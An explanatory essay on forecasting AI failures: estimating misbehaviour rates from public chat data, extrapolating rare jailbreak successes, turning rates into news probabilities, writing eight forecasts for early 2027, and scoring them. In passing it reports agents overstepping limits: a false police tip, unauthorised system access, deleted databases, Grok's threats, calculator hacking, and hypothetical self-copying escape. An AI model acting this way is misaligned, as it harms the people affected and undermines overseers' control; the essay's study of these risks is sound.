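People outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats without their names. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehaviour rates estimated from these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

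Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found that 95% of WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but can't show whether a new model is 50% worse than the last. An outsider with 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour whose true rate is 3 in 100,000.

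Old conversations can expose new faults. The public WildChat data revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no model had behaved that way when people wrote the conversations. But forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the behaviours most closely connected with agents, where the unadjusted errors were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

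Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For deception and similar behaviours, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. This increase is small and could be due to chance, but the effect varies by behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may be the only evidence that the model had doubts.

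Another comparison used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of them also appeared in a ranking from Anthropic's Petri, which tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods agreed on which model ranked higher in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. This suggests that both measure something real, though it may just be general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models, and nobody has checked the results for the other companies' models against those companies' private user conversations.

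An outsider also needs early access to the model to make a forecast before release. Without it, they can use WildChat to study the model's behaviour only once the public is using it.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Simulations can miss the failures that would cause the most alarm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if that simulation found no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion replies.

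One way to forecast misbehaviour rates is to measure how close a model comes to failing. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produces a refusal in a test might still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, defines a prompt's "elicitation probability" as the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. The researchers can calculate the chance of a specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without generating thousands of answers.

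They then look at the most dangerous prompts in a small test and estimate how much worse the worst prompt would be in a larger group. First they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

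The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, they set the share to 1/n and solve:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of about n prompts:

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

The pattern is easier to see if p is written as 1 in 10ᵏ. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, k shrinks by the same proportion. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (k = 4), then k shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

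| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure here, but could still forecast that 100,000 prompts would include one with a real chance of causing a failure.

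The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the extremes of many distributions approach one of three forms, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the line.

The method also needs to account for prompts that are only slightly dangerous, because there are so many of them. If each of n prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

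1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this could be high even when no single prompt had a high chance of success.

The main tests used requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

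The largest extrapolations covered a factor of 1,000, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones is a factor of a million. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts the forecasts covered. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, so their prompts may become quite different from those in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on WildChat prompts labelled "toxic", forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

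A small test can miss an entire kind of prompt. If one user in 50,000 writes in a style that reliably confuses the model, a line fitted to everyone else's prompts won't reflect this, and no better formula could fix that. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial settings, but the improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller.

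Other researchers are trying to measure the tiny probabilities more accurately. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the change. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10, and the original is a million times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then about 1 in 10 million, and a few hundred samples could be enough to estimate it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops another way to estimate the probability of a single rare event and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Better measurements would make the fitted line more reliable, but they wouldn't make up for a kind of prompt missing from the test.

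### From a misbehaviour rate to a headline

As in the earlier example of AI scribes, the expected number of news stories is the rate of failure (r) times the number of replies (N) times the chance that any one failure becomes a story (q). If the failures are independent and both r and q are small, the chance of at least one story is about

1 − e^(−rNq)

If a chatbot does something shocking once in 10 million replies and gives a billion replies in a quarter, it will fail about 100 times. If each failure has a 1% chance of reaching the press, the expected number of stories is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The failure rate, number of replies and chance of press coverage are made up, but OpenAI's errors in its own forecasts show how uncertain such an estimate would be. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but its forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of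 21.

| True failure rate | Expected stories | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 21 times lower than forecast | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1.5 times lower | 0.67 | 49% |
| As forecast | 1 | 63% |
| 1.5 times higher | 1.5 | 78% |
| 21 times higher | 21 | Almost 100% |

A forecast with a typical error is still useful, but an error as large as the calculator error would make it almost worthless. For a failure this rare, forecasters would have to extrapolate the rate, which might be even less accurate.

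The chance of publicity is even harder to estimate. At the rate OpenAI measured, calculator hacking would occur 352,000 times in a billion replies. If each case had a 1% chance of publicity, that would produce about 3,500 news stories. The real chance must be far smaller, because users who get the right answer to a sum have little reason to contact a journalist.

Even serious failures rarely become public. Mengesha and colleagues counted 12 database entries for about 4 million badly handled conversations about suicide or self-harm, or about one for every 330,000. At that rate, 100 failures would have only a 0.03% chance of producing an entry. The rate is probably higher for the imagined failure, because most of those conversations were much less shocking. But 1% and 1 in 330,000 differ by a factor of 3,300, far more than the worst error in OpenAI's forecasts.

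Whether one failure is reported may not be independent of whether the others are. If journalists are busy with an election, for example, they may report none of them. If 100 failures each have a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one story is 63% if the reports are independent, but 1% in the extreme case where the press would report either all of the failures or none.

Outsiders have only rough substitutes for most of the information they need.

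| Input | Who has it | Public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations | The developer | WildChat, from 2023 and 2024 |
| The model before release | The developer and selected testers | The previous model |
| The model's full reasoning | The developer | Its replies and use of tools |
| Number of replies | The developer | Estimates from published user numbers |
| How many failures the safeguards stop | The developer, at least in part | None |
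| Chance that a failure becomes news | Nobody | Counts of past stories |

A forecaster can avoid estimating several of these inputs by starting from past news stories and using only the predicted *change* in the misbehaviour rate. Suppose that stories about ChatGPT producing forbidden sexual content have appeared in one quarter out of five. A 20% chance per quarter corresponds to an average of 0.22 stories per quarter. OpenAI forecast 40% more such content from GPT-5.6 Sol, which would raise the average to 0.31 and the chance of at least one story to 27%. The forecaster doesn't need to know the number of replies or the chance of publicity, as long as neither has changed much. If twice as many people now use the chatbot, the forecaster should also double the new average, which raises the chance to 46%.

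## Writing and recording a set of predictions for early 2027

Forecasters can also use counts of past news stories to set a starting probability for failures whose rates no developer has measured. The eight forecasts here use such counts where they exist. They cover the first half of 2027 and range from invented references in a government report to an AI agent that copies itself. The probabilities are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably use the same counts and reach a figure 10 or 20 percentage points higher or lower.

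### Invented references in a government document

Forecasters have to write the criteria first, because the criteria determine which past incidents are comparable. A forecast about invented references might read: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, a national newspaper or public broadcaster will report for the first time that a document cites a publication that does not exist, and that people suspect AI of inventing it. A national, state or provincial government must have written the document or paid for it. Court filings do not count."

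Atherton's four quarterly roundups list the 466 incidents that editors added to the AI Incident Database between August 2025 and July 2026, and four of those incidents fit.

| Document | Incident date | When editors added it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | 22 August 2025 | August to October 2025 |
| Deloitte's health workforce report for Newfoundland and Labrador | 29 May 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
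| South Africa's draft national AI policy | 10 April 2026 | February to April 2026 |
| South African Home Affairs white paper | 30 April 2026 | May to July 2026 |

Excluding court filings changes the count. Atherton also lists invented quotations in a brief by a US Justice Department attorney and false citations in two appeals by Britain's Crown Prosecution Service. A forecaster who included filings by government lawyers would count at least six incidents.

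Four incidents in twelve months is an average of two in six months. If they happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is

1 − e^(−2) = 86%

This treats the rate as known, but four incidents in a year could easily come from a true average of two a year or of seven. A standard correction averages over the plausible rates. If k incidents happened in the past T months, the chance of at least one in the next t months is

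1 − (T ÷ (T + t))ᵏ

With k = 4, T = 12 and t = 6, the result is 1 − (12/18)⁴, or 80%.

The four incidents may not be independent, since Deloitte wrote two of the documents and the South African government published the other two within three weeks. If each pair counts as a single event, k is 2 and the probability falls to 56%.

The database also misses cases, so the true rate is probably higher than the count. Officials are using AI more, though some departments have presumably started checking their references after reading about Deloitte. A forecast of 75% seems reasonable.

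### Which date the deadline applies to

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the model inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips.

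Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The public therefore learned of the tip 83 days after it was sent. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Suppose someone had forecast, separately for each quarter, that an AI agent would submit false information to a police force. The quarter in which the Philadelphia case counted would depend on what the deadline applied to.

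| The deadline applies to | July to September 2026 | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Yes | No |
| Its disclosure | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

If the deadline applies to the event, the first forecast came true, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known that on 30 September. A resolver would have marked it "no" and had to reverse the decision nine days later. If the incident and its disclosure must both fall within the quarter, the incident never counts. Longer periods reduce this problem but don't remove it. The first half of 2027 has 181 days, so an incident that took 83 days to surface would have to happen in the first 98 to count. Requiring both dates to fall within the period would exclude 46% of such incidents.

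Some incidents take longer to surface. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic overlooked the transcripts in its first search, found them in August while gathering material to share with the evaluation group METR, and published the case on 9 September. A six-month forecast that required an incident to both happen and become public within its window could not have counted this one.

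The disclosure date is usually the better choice because anyone can look it up. But the forecast then depends partly on how hard companies look for their own failures. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. If a rival did the same in 2027, old incidents could surface at once. So the criteria should also limit how old an event can be.

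Forecasters should also specify which source takes priority if two conflict. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected by the unintended model actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says only that the company briefed the White House about cases involving government websites. A forecast that an AI agent would interfere with a White House website could have resolved either way, depending on the source.

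### Sharpening two published forecasts

The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has included predictions for the following year since 2018. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

Every grade comes with a short explanation, so readers can check it. Some of the partials look generous. The 2023 edition predicted that a media company using generative AI would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election. This got a partial, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." Another partial went to a prediction that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but the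 graders found no attack that had prompted a debate. Counting both predictions as misses would lower the overall score, which gives partials half credit, only from 57% to 56%.

The record shows little about how well the team forecasts AI failures. Only three of the 59 predictions in a July 2026 breakdown concern safety, and none of those three is about an AI system failing. The predictions also lack probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The team argues that many of the events it predicted were unlikely, which would make 48% a better result than it seems, but without probabilities readers can't tell how unlikely they were.

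State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine open forecasts, three of them about incidents. One is that hackers will use AI to steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. The other two need more work before anyone could score them.

The first is that a US regulator or exchange will attribute "an abnormal stock move" to AI agents trading for ordinary investors. "Abnormal" could mean 3% or 30%, and an official could mention agents as one cause among five. A more precise version is: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the brokerage regulator FINRA or a US stock exchange will state in a published document that orders from individual investors' AI agents were a main cause of a one-day change of at least 10% in a US-listed share's price."

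The deadline here has to apply to the document's publication date. American regulators took almost five months to publish their full report on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. If a report took that long, requiring both the price change and the report to fall within the forecast period would leave only about five weeks for the price change to happen.

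Regulators blamed automated orders for the flash crash and for the August 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a trading firm. Two cases in the 34 half-years since January 2010 give a base rate of about 6%. But that rate covers every kind of automated trading, and personal AI agents probably place a very small share of orders, so the illustrative forecast is 1%.

The second prediction is that a deployed agent will copy itself "outside its environment" and keep operating after the original has stopped. "Itself" is unclear because an agent consists of a model plus the instructions and memory files that guide it, and it could copy only the files to a rented computer while using the same model over the internet. A hobbyist could also make the prediction come true by telling an agent to do this. A more precise version would be: "Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, a developer, government body or security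 firm will publish logs showing that an agent in ordinary use, without being told to, copied either its model or its instructions and memory to a computer where it had no permission to run, and acted from there after someone had shut down the original." "In ordinary use" excludes escapes from safety tests, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

None of the 466 database entries describes such a case. If agents have been in wide use for four half-years, Laplace's rule gives 1/6, or 17%. This is probably far too high, because the rule starts from 50% when there is no evidence, and this event needs several unlikely steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some agent makes an unauthorised copy, a 30% chance that the copy outlives the original, and a 50% chance that somebody publishes the logs. Multiplying these invented figures gives 3%.

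### The eight forecasts

Two of the other forecasts concern products that became available in autumn 2026. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that compete with Meta's Muse, can send email and buy things through a user's accounts. A Utah state pilot lets Nolla Health's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026).

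For every forecast in the table, the deciding source must first publish the information between 1 January and 30 June 2027, and the event must have happened on or after 1 January 2026. The starting figures for forecasts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 come from the formula with T = 12 and t = 6.

| | What must happen | Source that decides | Starting figure | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government document cites a publication that AI apparently invented | National newspaper or public broadcaster | 4 cases: 80% | 75% |
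| 2 | Dots or Muse spends at least $500 of a named user's money without approval | National newspaper or public broadcaster, citing the company's confirmation or the agent's log | 2 loosely similar cases: 56% | 35% |
| 3 | An AI agent sends false information to a public body without anyone asking it to | Statement by the public body or the developer | 1 case: 33% | 25% |
| 4 | A prescription from Utah's acne pilot puts a patient in hospital | Statement by the state or Nolla Health | No cases; 0.02 expected | 2% |
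| 5 | An AI product leaves at least 1 million people's records, or 1 million personal images, open to outsiders | Statement by the company or a regulator, or a security researcher's published evidence | 2 cases: 56% | 55% |
| 6 | Grok, xAI's chatbot, publicly posts written threats or abuse about a named person, even if a user asked for it | Two national news organisations | 1 or 2 cases: 33% or 56% | 50% |
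| 7 | Individual investors' AI agents move a share price by 10% | Regulator or exchange | 2 cases in 34 half-years: 6% | 1% |
| 8 | An agent copies itself and outlives the original | Published logs | Three invented steps: 3% | 3% |

The two past cases for forecast 2 are weak evidence because neither agent was an ordinary person's assistant. In one, according to Atherton, a Claude agent reportedly lost money running an office vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. In the other, someone used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. If they count together as one good case, the probability is 33%. The millions of people now using personal agents should raise that probability, but the criteria should lower it because they require a named user, one of two products and national coverage.

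Forecast 3 is based on the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic has since turned off internet access for its models during internal testing, so an exact repeat is less likely in early 2027. But the same failure could now also happen through personal agents that send email.

For forecast 4, the database would be misleading. Atherton's roundups include four cases in which a chatbot's medical advice allegedly harmed someone or delayed treatment. In one, ChatGPT reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute for table salt's chloride, and the user ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. Four cases would give 80% for a forecast about any chatbot. But the Utah system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions. If it writes 2,000 prescriptions by June, one in 10,000 puts a patient in hospital, and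 one such case in 10 becomes public, the expected number of public cases is

2,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 0.02

and the probability is about 2%. The three inputs are made up, and the last two could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The two leaks behind forecast 5 exposed the data of 64 million people who had applied for jobs at McDonald's and nearly 2 million images from a platform called Secret Desires. In August 2026, just after the twelve months ended, the OECD monitor recorded that a face-search service, ClarityCheck, had left more than 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. The count excludes this case because extending the period whenever a new case turns up would overestimate the rate. Editors added both of the earlier leaks during the twelve months, but the McDonald's leak dates from June 2025, so a count by event date would include only Secret Desires. Moving the period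 forward by a month would add ClarityCheck to that count and bring it back to two.

Forecast 6 has two starting probabilities, 23 percentage points apart, because cases can be counted by the date editors added them or the date they happened. Editors added two cases during the twelve months. In one, Grok reportedly threatened a Minnesota attorney, and in the other, it reportedly posted sexist abuse about Switzerland's finance minister. The threats date from 8 July 2025, before the twelve months began, so a count by event date includes only the second case.

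Adding a threshold can bring a forecast closer to even odds, where the result is a better test of the forecaster's skill. Atherton's roundups list five cases in which an AI agent reportedly deleted a user's files or a company's data. A forecast of another such case would start at 87%. In two of them, the agent reportedly deleted a company's live database, so a forecast limited to live databases would start at 56%.

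### Incident reports that the public can't read

The public will probably not see legally required incident reports, which would otherwise seem an ideal source. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law exempts these reports from California's public-records act. Starting in 2027, the office must produce a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

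New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report to the state. They don't have to inform the public, so individual New York reports will probably stay confidential too.

So neither law can settle a forecast about a named company unless the company or the state publishes more than it has to. California's yearly report could settle a different kind of forecast, such as "The first yearly report under SB 53 will count at least one critical safety incident." The criteria would have to specify what happens if the report is late or leaves out the number. Both laws also use narrow definitions, so only one of the eight forecasts, the one about a self-copying agent, seems likely to involve an incident that developers would have to report.

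### Recording the forecasts

A forecaster who keeps the list in a private file can change it after the fact, and the file's date proves little because anyone can reset a computer's clock. Each of the following steps prevents one kind of cheating but not others.

| Step | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Post the forecasts publicly, with a date | Claiming afterwards to have predicted something | Editing the post, if the author controls the website |
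| Save a copy in an independent web archive | Changing or deleting the post unnoticed | Losing the copy if the archive removes it or shuts down |
| Publish a cryptographic hash of a private forecast | Changing the private text later | Never revealing the text |
| Keep a dated log of changes | Passing off a late probability as an early one | Making vague criteria that the author can reinterpret without changing a word |
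| Publish every forecast and its result | Showing only the successes | Discarding forecasts before publication, or using several names |

Some forecasts should stay private for a while. If a forecaster expects a leak because a company has left a database unprotected, publishing the forecast could help someone steal the data. A hash lets the forecaster commit to the text without revealing it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 64 letters and digits. Changing even a comma produces a different result, and no publicly known method can find a second text with the same hash. The forecaster publishes the hash in January and the text in July, and anyone can then hash the text and check that the result matches the one published in January.

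A hash alone may not hide a short forecast. If readers can guess the wording, they can hash it with every whole-number probability from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 results matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing it makes this impractical. The forecaster has to keep both the string and the exact text, because readers will need both to check the hash.

Hashes also make it easy to hide failures. Eight yes-or-no forecasts can turn out in 256 ways, so someone could publish 256 hashes, one for each combination, and later reveal only the one whose forecasts were all correct. To prevent this, a forecaster can put all the private forecasts in one file, publish a single hash, and announce in advance how many forecasts the file contains and when they will publish the text. If the text doesn't appear by that date, readers should treat every forecast as a failure.

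Forecasters should add new entries to a change log without erasing old ones. If Meta starts requiring Muse users to confirm every purchase, the forecaster might lower forecast 2 from 35% to 20% in March. The forecaster would log the date, both numbers and the reason, so a scorer could use either the original forecast or the update.

Changes to the wording are more serious. State of AI Report promises never to edit a prediction's original wording after publication. But according to a note on its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction from the year before so that it would come true if a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models. The prediction counts as a hit, partly because large cloud companies were designing their own chips. The team disclosed the change, so readers can disagree with the grade. It would be stricter to grade the original wording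 and enter the broader version as a new forecast, with its own date and probability.

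## Scoring a set of predictions and telling skill from luck

In July 2027 anyone will be able to calculate the average Brier score of the eight forecasts for early 2027. To tell whether that average shows skill rather than luck, they will need to compare it with the score of someone who knew less and answered the same questions.

### Choosing a baseline

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calls this opponent the "(lazy) forecaster to beat". The obvious lazy forecast is a base rate written down in advance.

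Another lazy method is to predict the same result as last period. This can work well for yearly counts but is usually weak for yes-or-no questions. Suppose some kind of incident happens in one quarter out of five, independently of the quarter before. Someone who predicts 100% after a quarter with an incident and 0% after a quarter without one will be wrong 32% of the time, which gives a Brier score of 0.32. Predicting 20% every time scores 0.16, which is half the error. The rule beats the base rate only if more than 60% of quarters with an incident are followed by another quarter with one.

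A crowd is much harder to beat, because its members have probably looked up the base rate already. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. On questions from prediction markets, 442 of them scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. One superforecaster points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that, with enough attempts, an AI system will pass such a mark by chance.

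Language models are now an equally demanding baseline and are cheap to run. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best AI systems level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) considers it an open problem how far this success extends to less traditional questions.

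Forecasters should put their questions to the model on the day they record their own answers, and save its replies. Later replies may draw on information about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that even searches limited to old pages can reveal information about later events. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the pandemic had changed how the search engine ranked pages.

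Forecasters also need to commit to their predictions before they see the crowd's or the model's answer. In 2010 MacKay won his university department's World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 points. The runner-up, his head of department, had been submitting the bookmakers' odds.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an expert and a novice answer 40 independent questions about AI failures. Ten of the events have a true probability of 50%, and the other 30 have one of 10%. The expert knows these probabilities and gives them as forecasts. The novice knows only that about one event in five happens, and forecasts 20% for every question.

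The novice's expected score is worse than the expert's by the square of the novice's error. This is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 on each uncertain question and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 on each unlikely one. The average over the whole set is

(10 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.01) ÷ 40 = 0.03

so the expert expects a Brier score of 0.13 and the novice 0.16.

Luck can easily hide a lead of 0.03. If two forecasts differ by d and the true probability is p, the difference between their scores on that question has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). That is 0.30 for the uncertain questions and 0.06 for the unlikely ones. The standard error of the average lead is therefore

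√(10 × 0.30² + 30 × 0.06²) ÷ 40 = 0.025

and the expected lead is only about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they rule out luck.

| Independent questions | Expected lead, in standard errors | Chance that the actual lead exceeds two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 40 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 112 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 225 | 2.8 | 80% |

Even with 112 questions, the expert has only a 50% chance of passing the test. With 40 questions, the novice has about a 10% chance of beating the expert and a 4% chance of tying, although the expert knows every probability exactly.

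Eight forecasts are too few to tell skill from luck. Even if the illustrative probabilities for early 2027 were exactly right, we would expect them to outscore their starting figures by only about a quarter of a standard error. A forecaster who published a similar list every six months would need about 29 years for the expected lead to reach two standard errors.

Forecasters can tell skill from luck with fewer questions if they choose ones on which they strongly disagree with the baseline. The difference between the expert's and the novice's scores would reach two standard errors after 45 questions if all were like the ten uncertain ones, where their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points, but only after 144 if all were like the 30 unlikely ones.

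In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but MacKay gives a limit that does not depend on them. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ (the square root of the average squared difference), the standard error of the gap between their scores over N independent questions is at most δ/√N. In the example this gives 0.027, close to the exact 0.025. MacKay uses this limit to conclude that he probably won his own contest by luck.

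Comparing the two forecasters question by question also helps, because a surprising failure that hurts both scores is little evidence of which forecaster is better. In the example, treating the two averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.047 instead of 0.025. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses a paired comparison for this reason.

A set of answers can also show why one forecaster did better. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Let f be the share of all events that happened, and let fₖ be the share that happened in group k, which contains nₖ of the N forecasts and has a stated probability of qₖ. Then

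Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σnₖ(fₖ − f)²/N + Σnₖ(qₖ − fₖ)²/N

The first term is the score for always predicting the overall rate. The second is the reward for separating likely events from unlikely ones, and the third is the penalty for poor calibration. If events happen exactly as often as the expert expects, these terms are 0.16, 0.03 and 0. An overconfident expert who sorted the questions equally well but predicted 70% and 0% would receive a penalty of 0.0175, more than half the reward.

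Picking the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate all gave nearly the same probabilities and got nearly the same score, while some less accurate contestants made errors that happened to lean towards the outcomes. Better forecasters won more often when Aldous made everyone less accurate, and real contestants probably share more of their errors than the simulated ones did. Still, someone who searches 300 commentators after a spectacular AI failure and picks the one with the best record may well have picked someone who was lucky.

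Contests between human forecasters rarely have enough questions to separate skill from luck. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used the real forecasts of 57 people and estimated that the winner would need about 576 matches, compared with the tournament's 64, to have a 95% chance of finishing first, assuming the winner's probabilities were exactly right.

### Questions that succeed or fail together

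These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose a company plans to launch a personal agent in February, and a forecaster predicts that it will overspend, email the wrong person, delete files and leak a password. If the launch slips to July, all four predictions fail for the same reason.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that m questions in groups of b that always turn out alike count as only m/b independent questions. If the 40 questions in the example came from ten launches with four perfectly linked questions each, they would count as ten, and the expert's expected lead would fall to 0.6 standard errors.

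Real links are usually weaker. If the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the number of independent questions is

m ÷ (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

If 40 questions fall into groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes within each group, they provide about as much information as 21 independent questions. The forecaster can reduce this problem by spreading questions over different companies, products and causes, or by scoring each launch as one unit.

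Adding questions doesn't help if one hidden factor affects them all. In another example from Frongillo and colleagues, every event has the same probability, which is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. The correct forecast is 50% until someone learns which it is. But in a long contest against one rival who always says 25% and another who always says 75%, one of the rivals will almost certainly win. Press interest could be such a factor for AI failures. In a year when newspapers report every chatbot error, an alarmist would beat a careful forecaster on nearly the whole list. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasters can exploit this by betting on one shared outcome, such as the winner of an election, and adjusting all their other answers to fit. They may then top the leaderboard half the time, though they do terribly the rest of the time.

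### Open-ended predictions

Some forecasters would rather name failures than answer set questions. They might list 20 failures in January and ask judges in July to look for matches among the incidents that have happened since. Two measures summarise the result:

Precision = predictions that came true ÷ predictions made

Recall = notable incidents that were on the list ÷ all notable incidents

If six of the 20 predictions come true, precision is 30%. If two of those six predictions describe the same event, and the six together match five of the period's 50 notable incidents, recall is 10%. Forecasters should report both, since they can get 100% precision with one safe prediction or high recall with a list of thousands.

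"Notable" needs a rule that everyone agrees on in advance. Editors added 466 incidents to the AI Incident Database in a year. If each prediction matches at most one of them, a list of 20 can't have a recall above about 4%. The rule could limit the count to incidents with more press coverage. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four per incident, so "notable" might mean at least ten reports.

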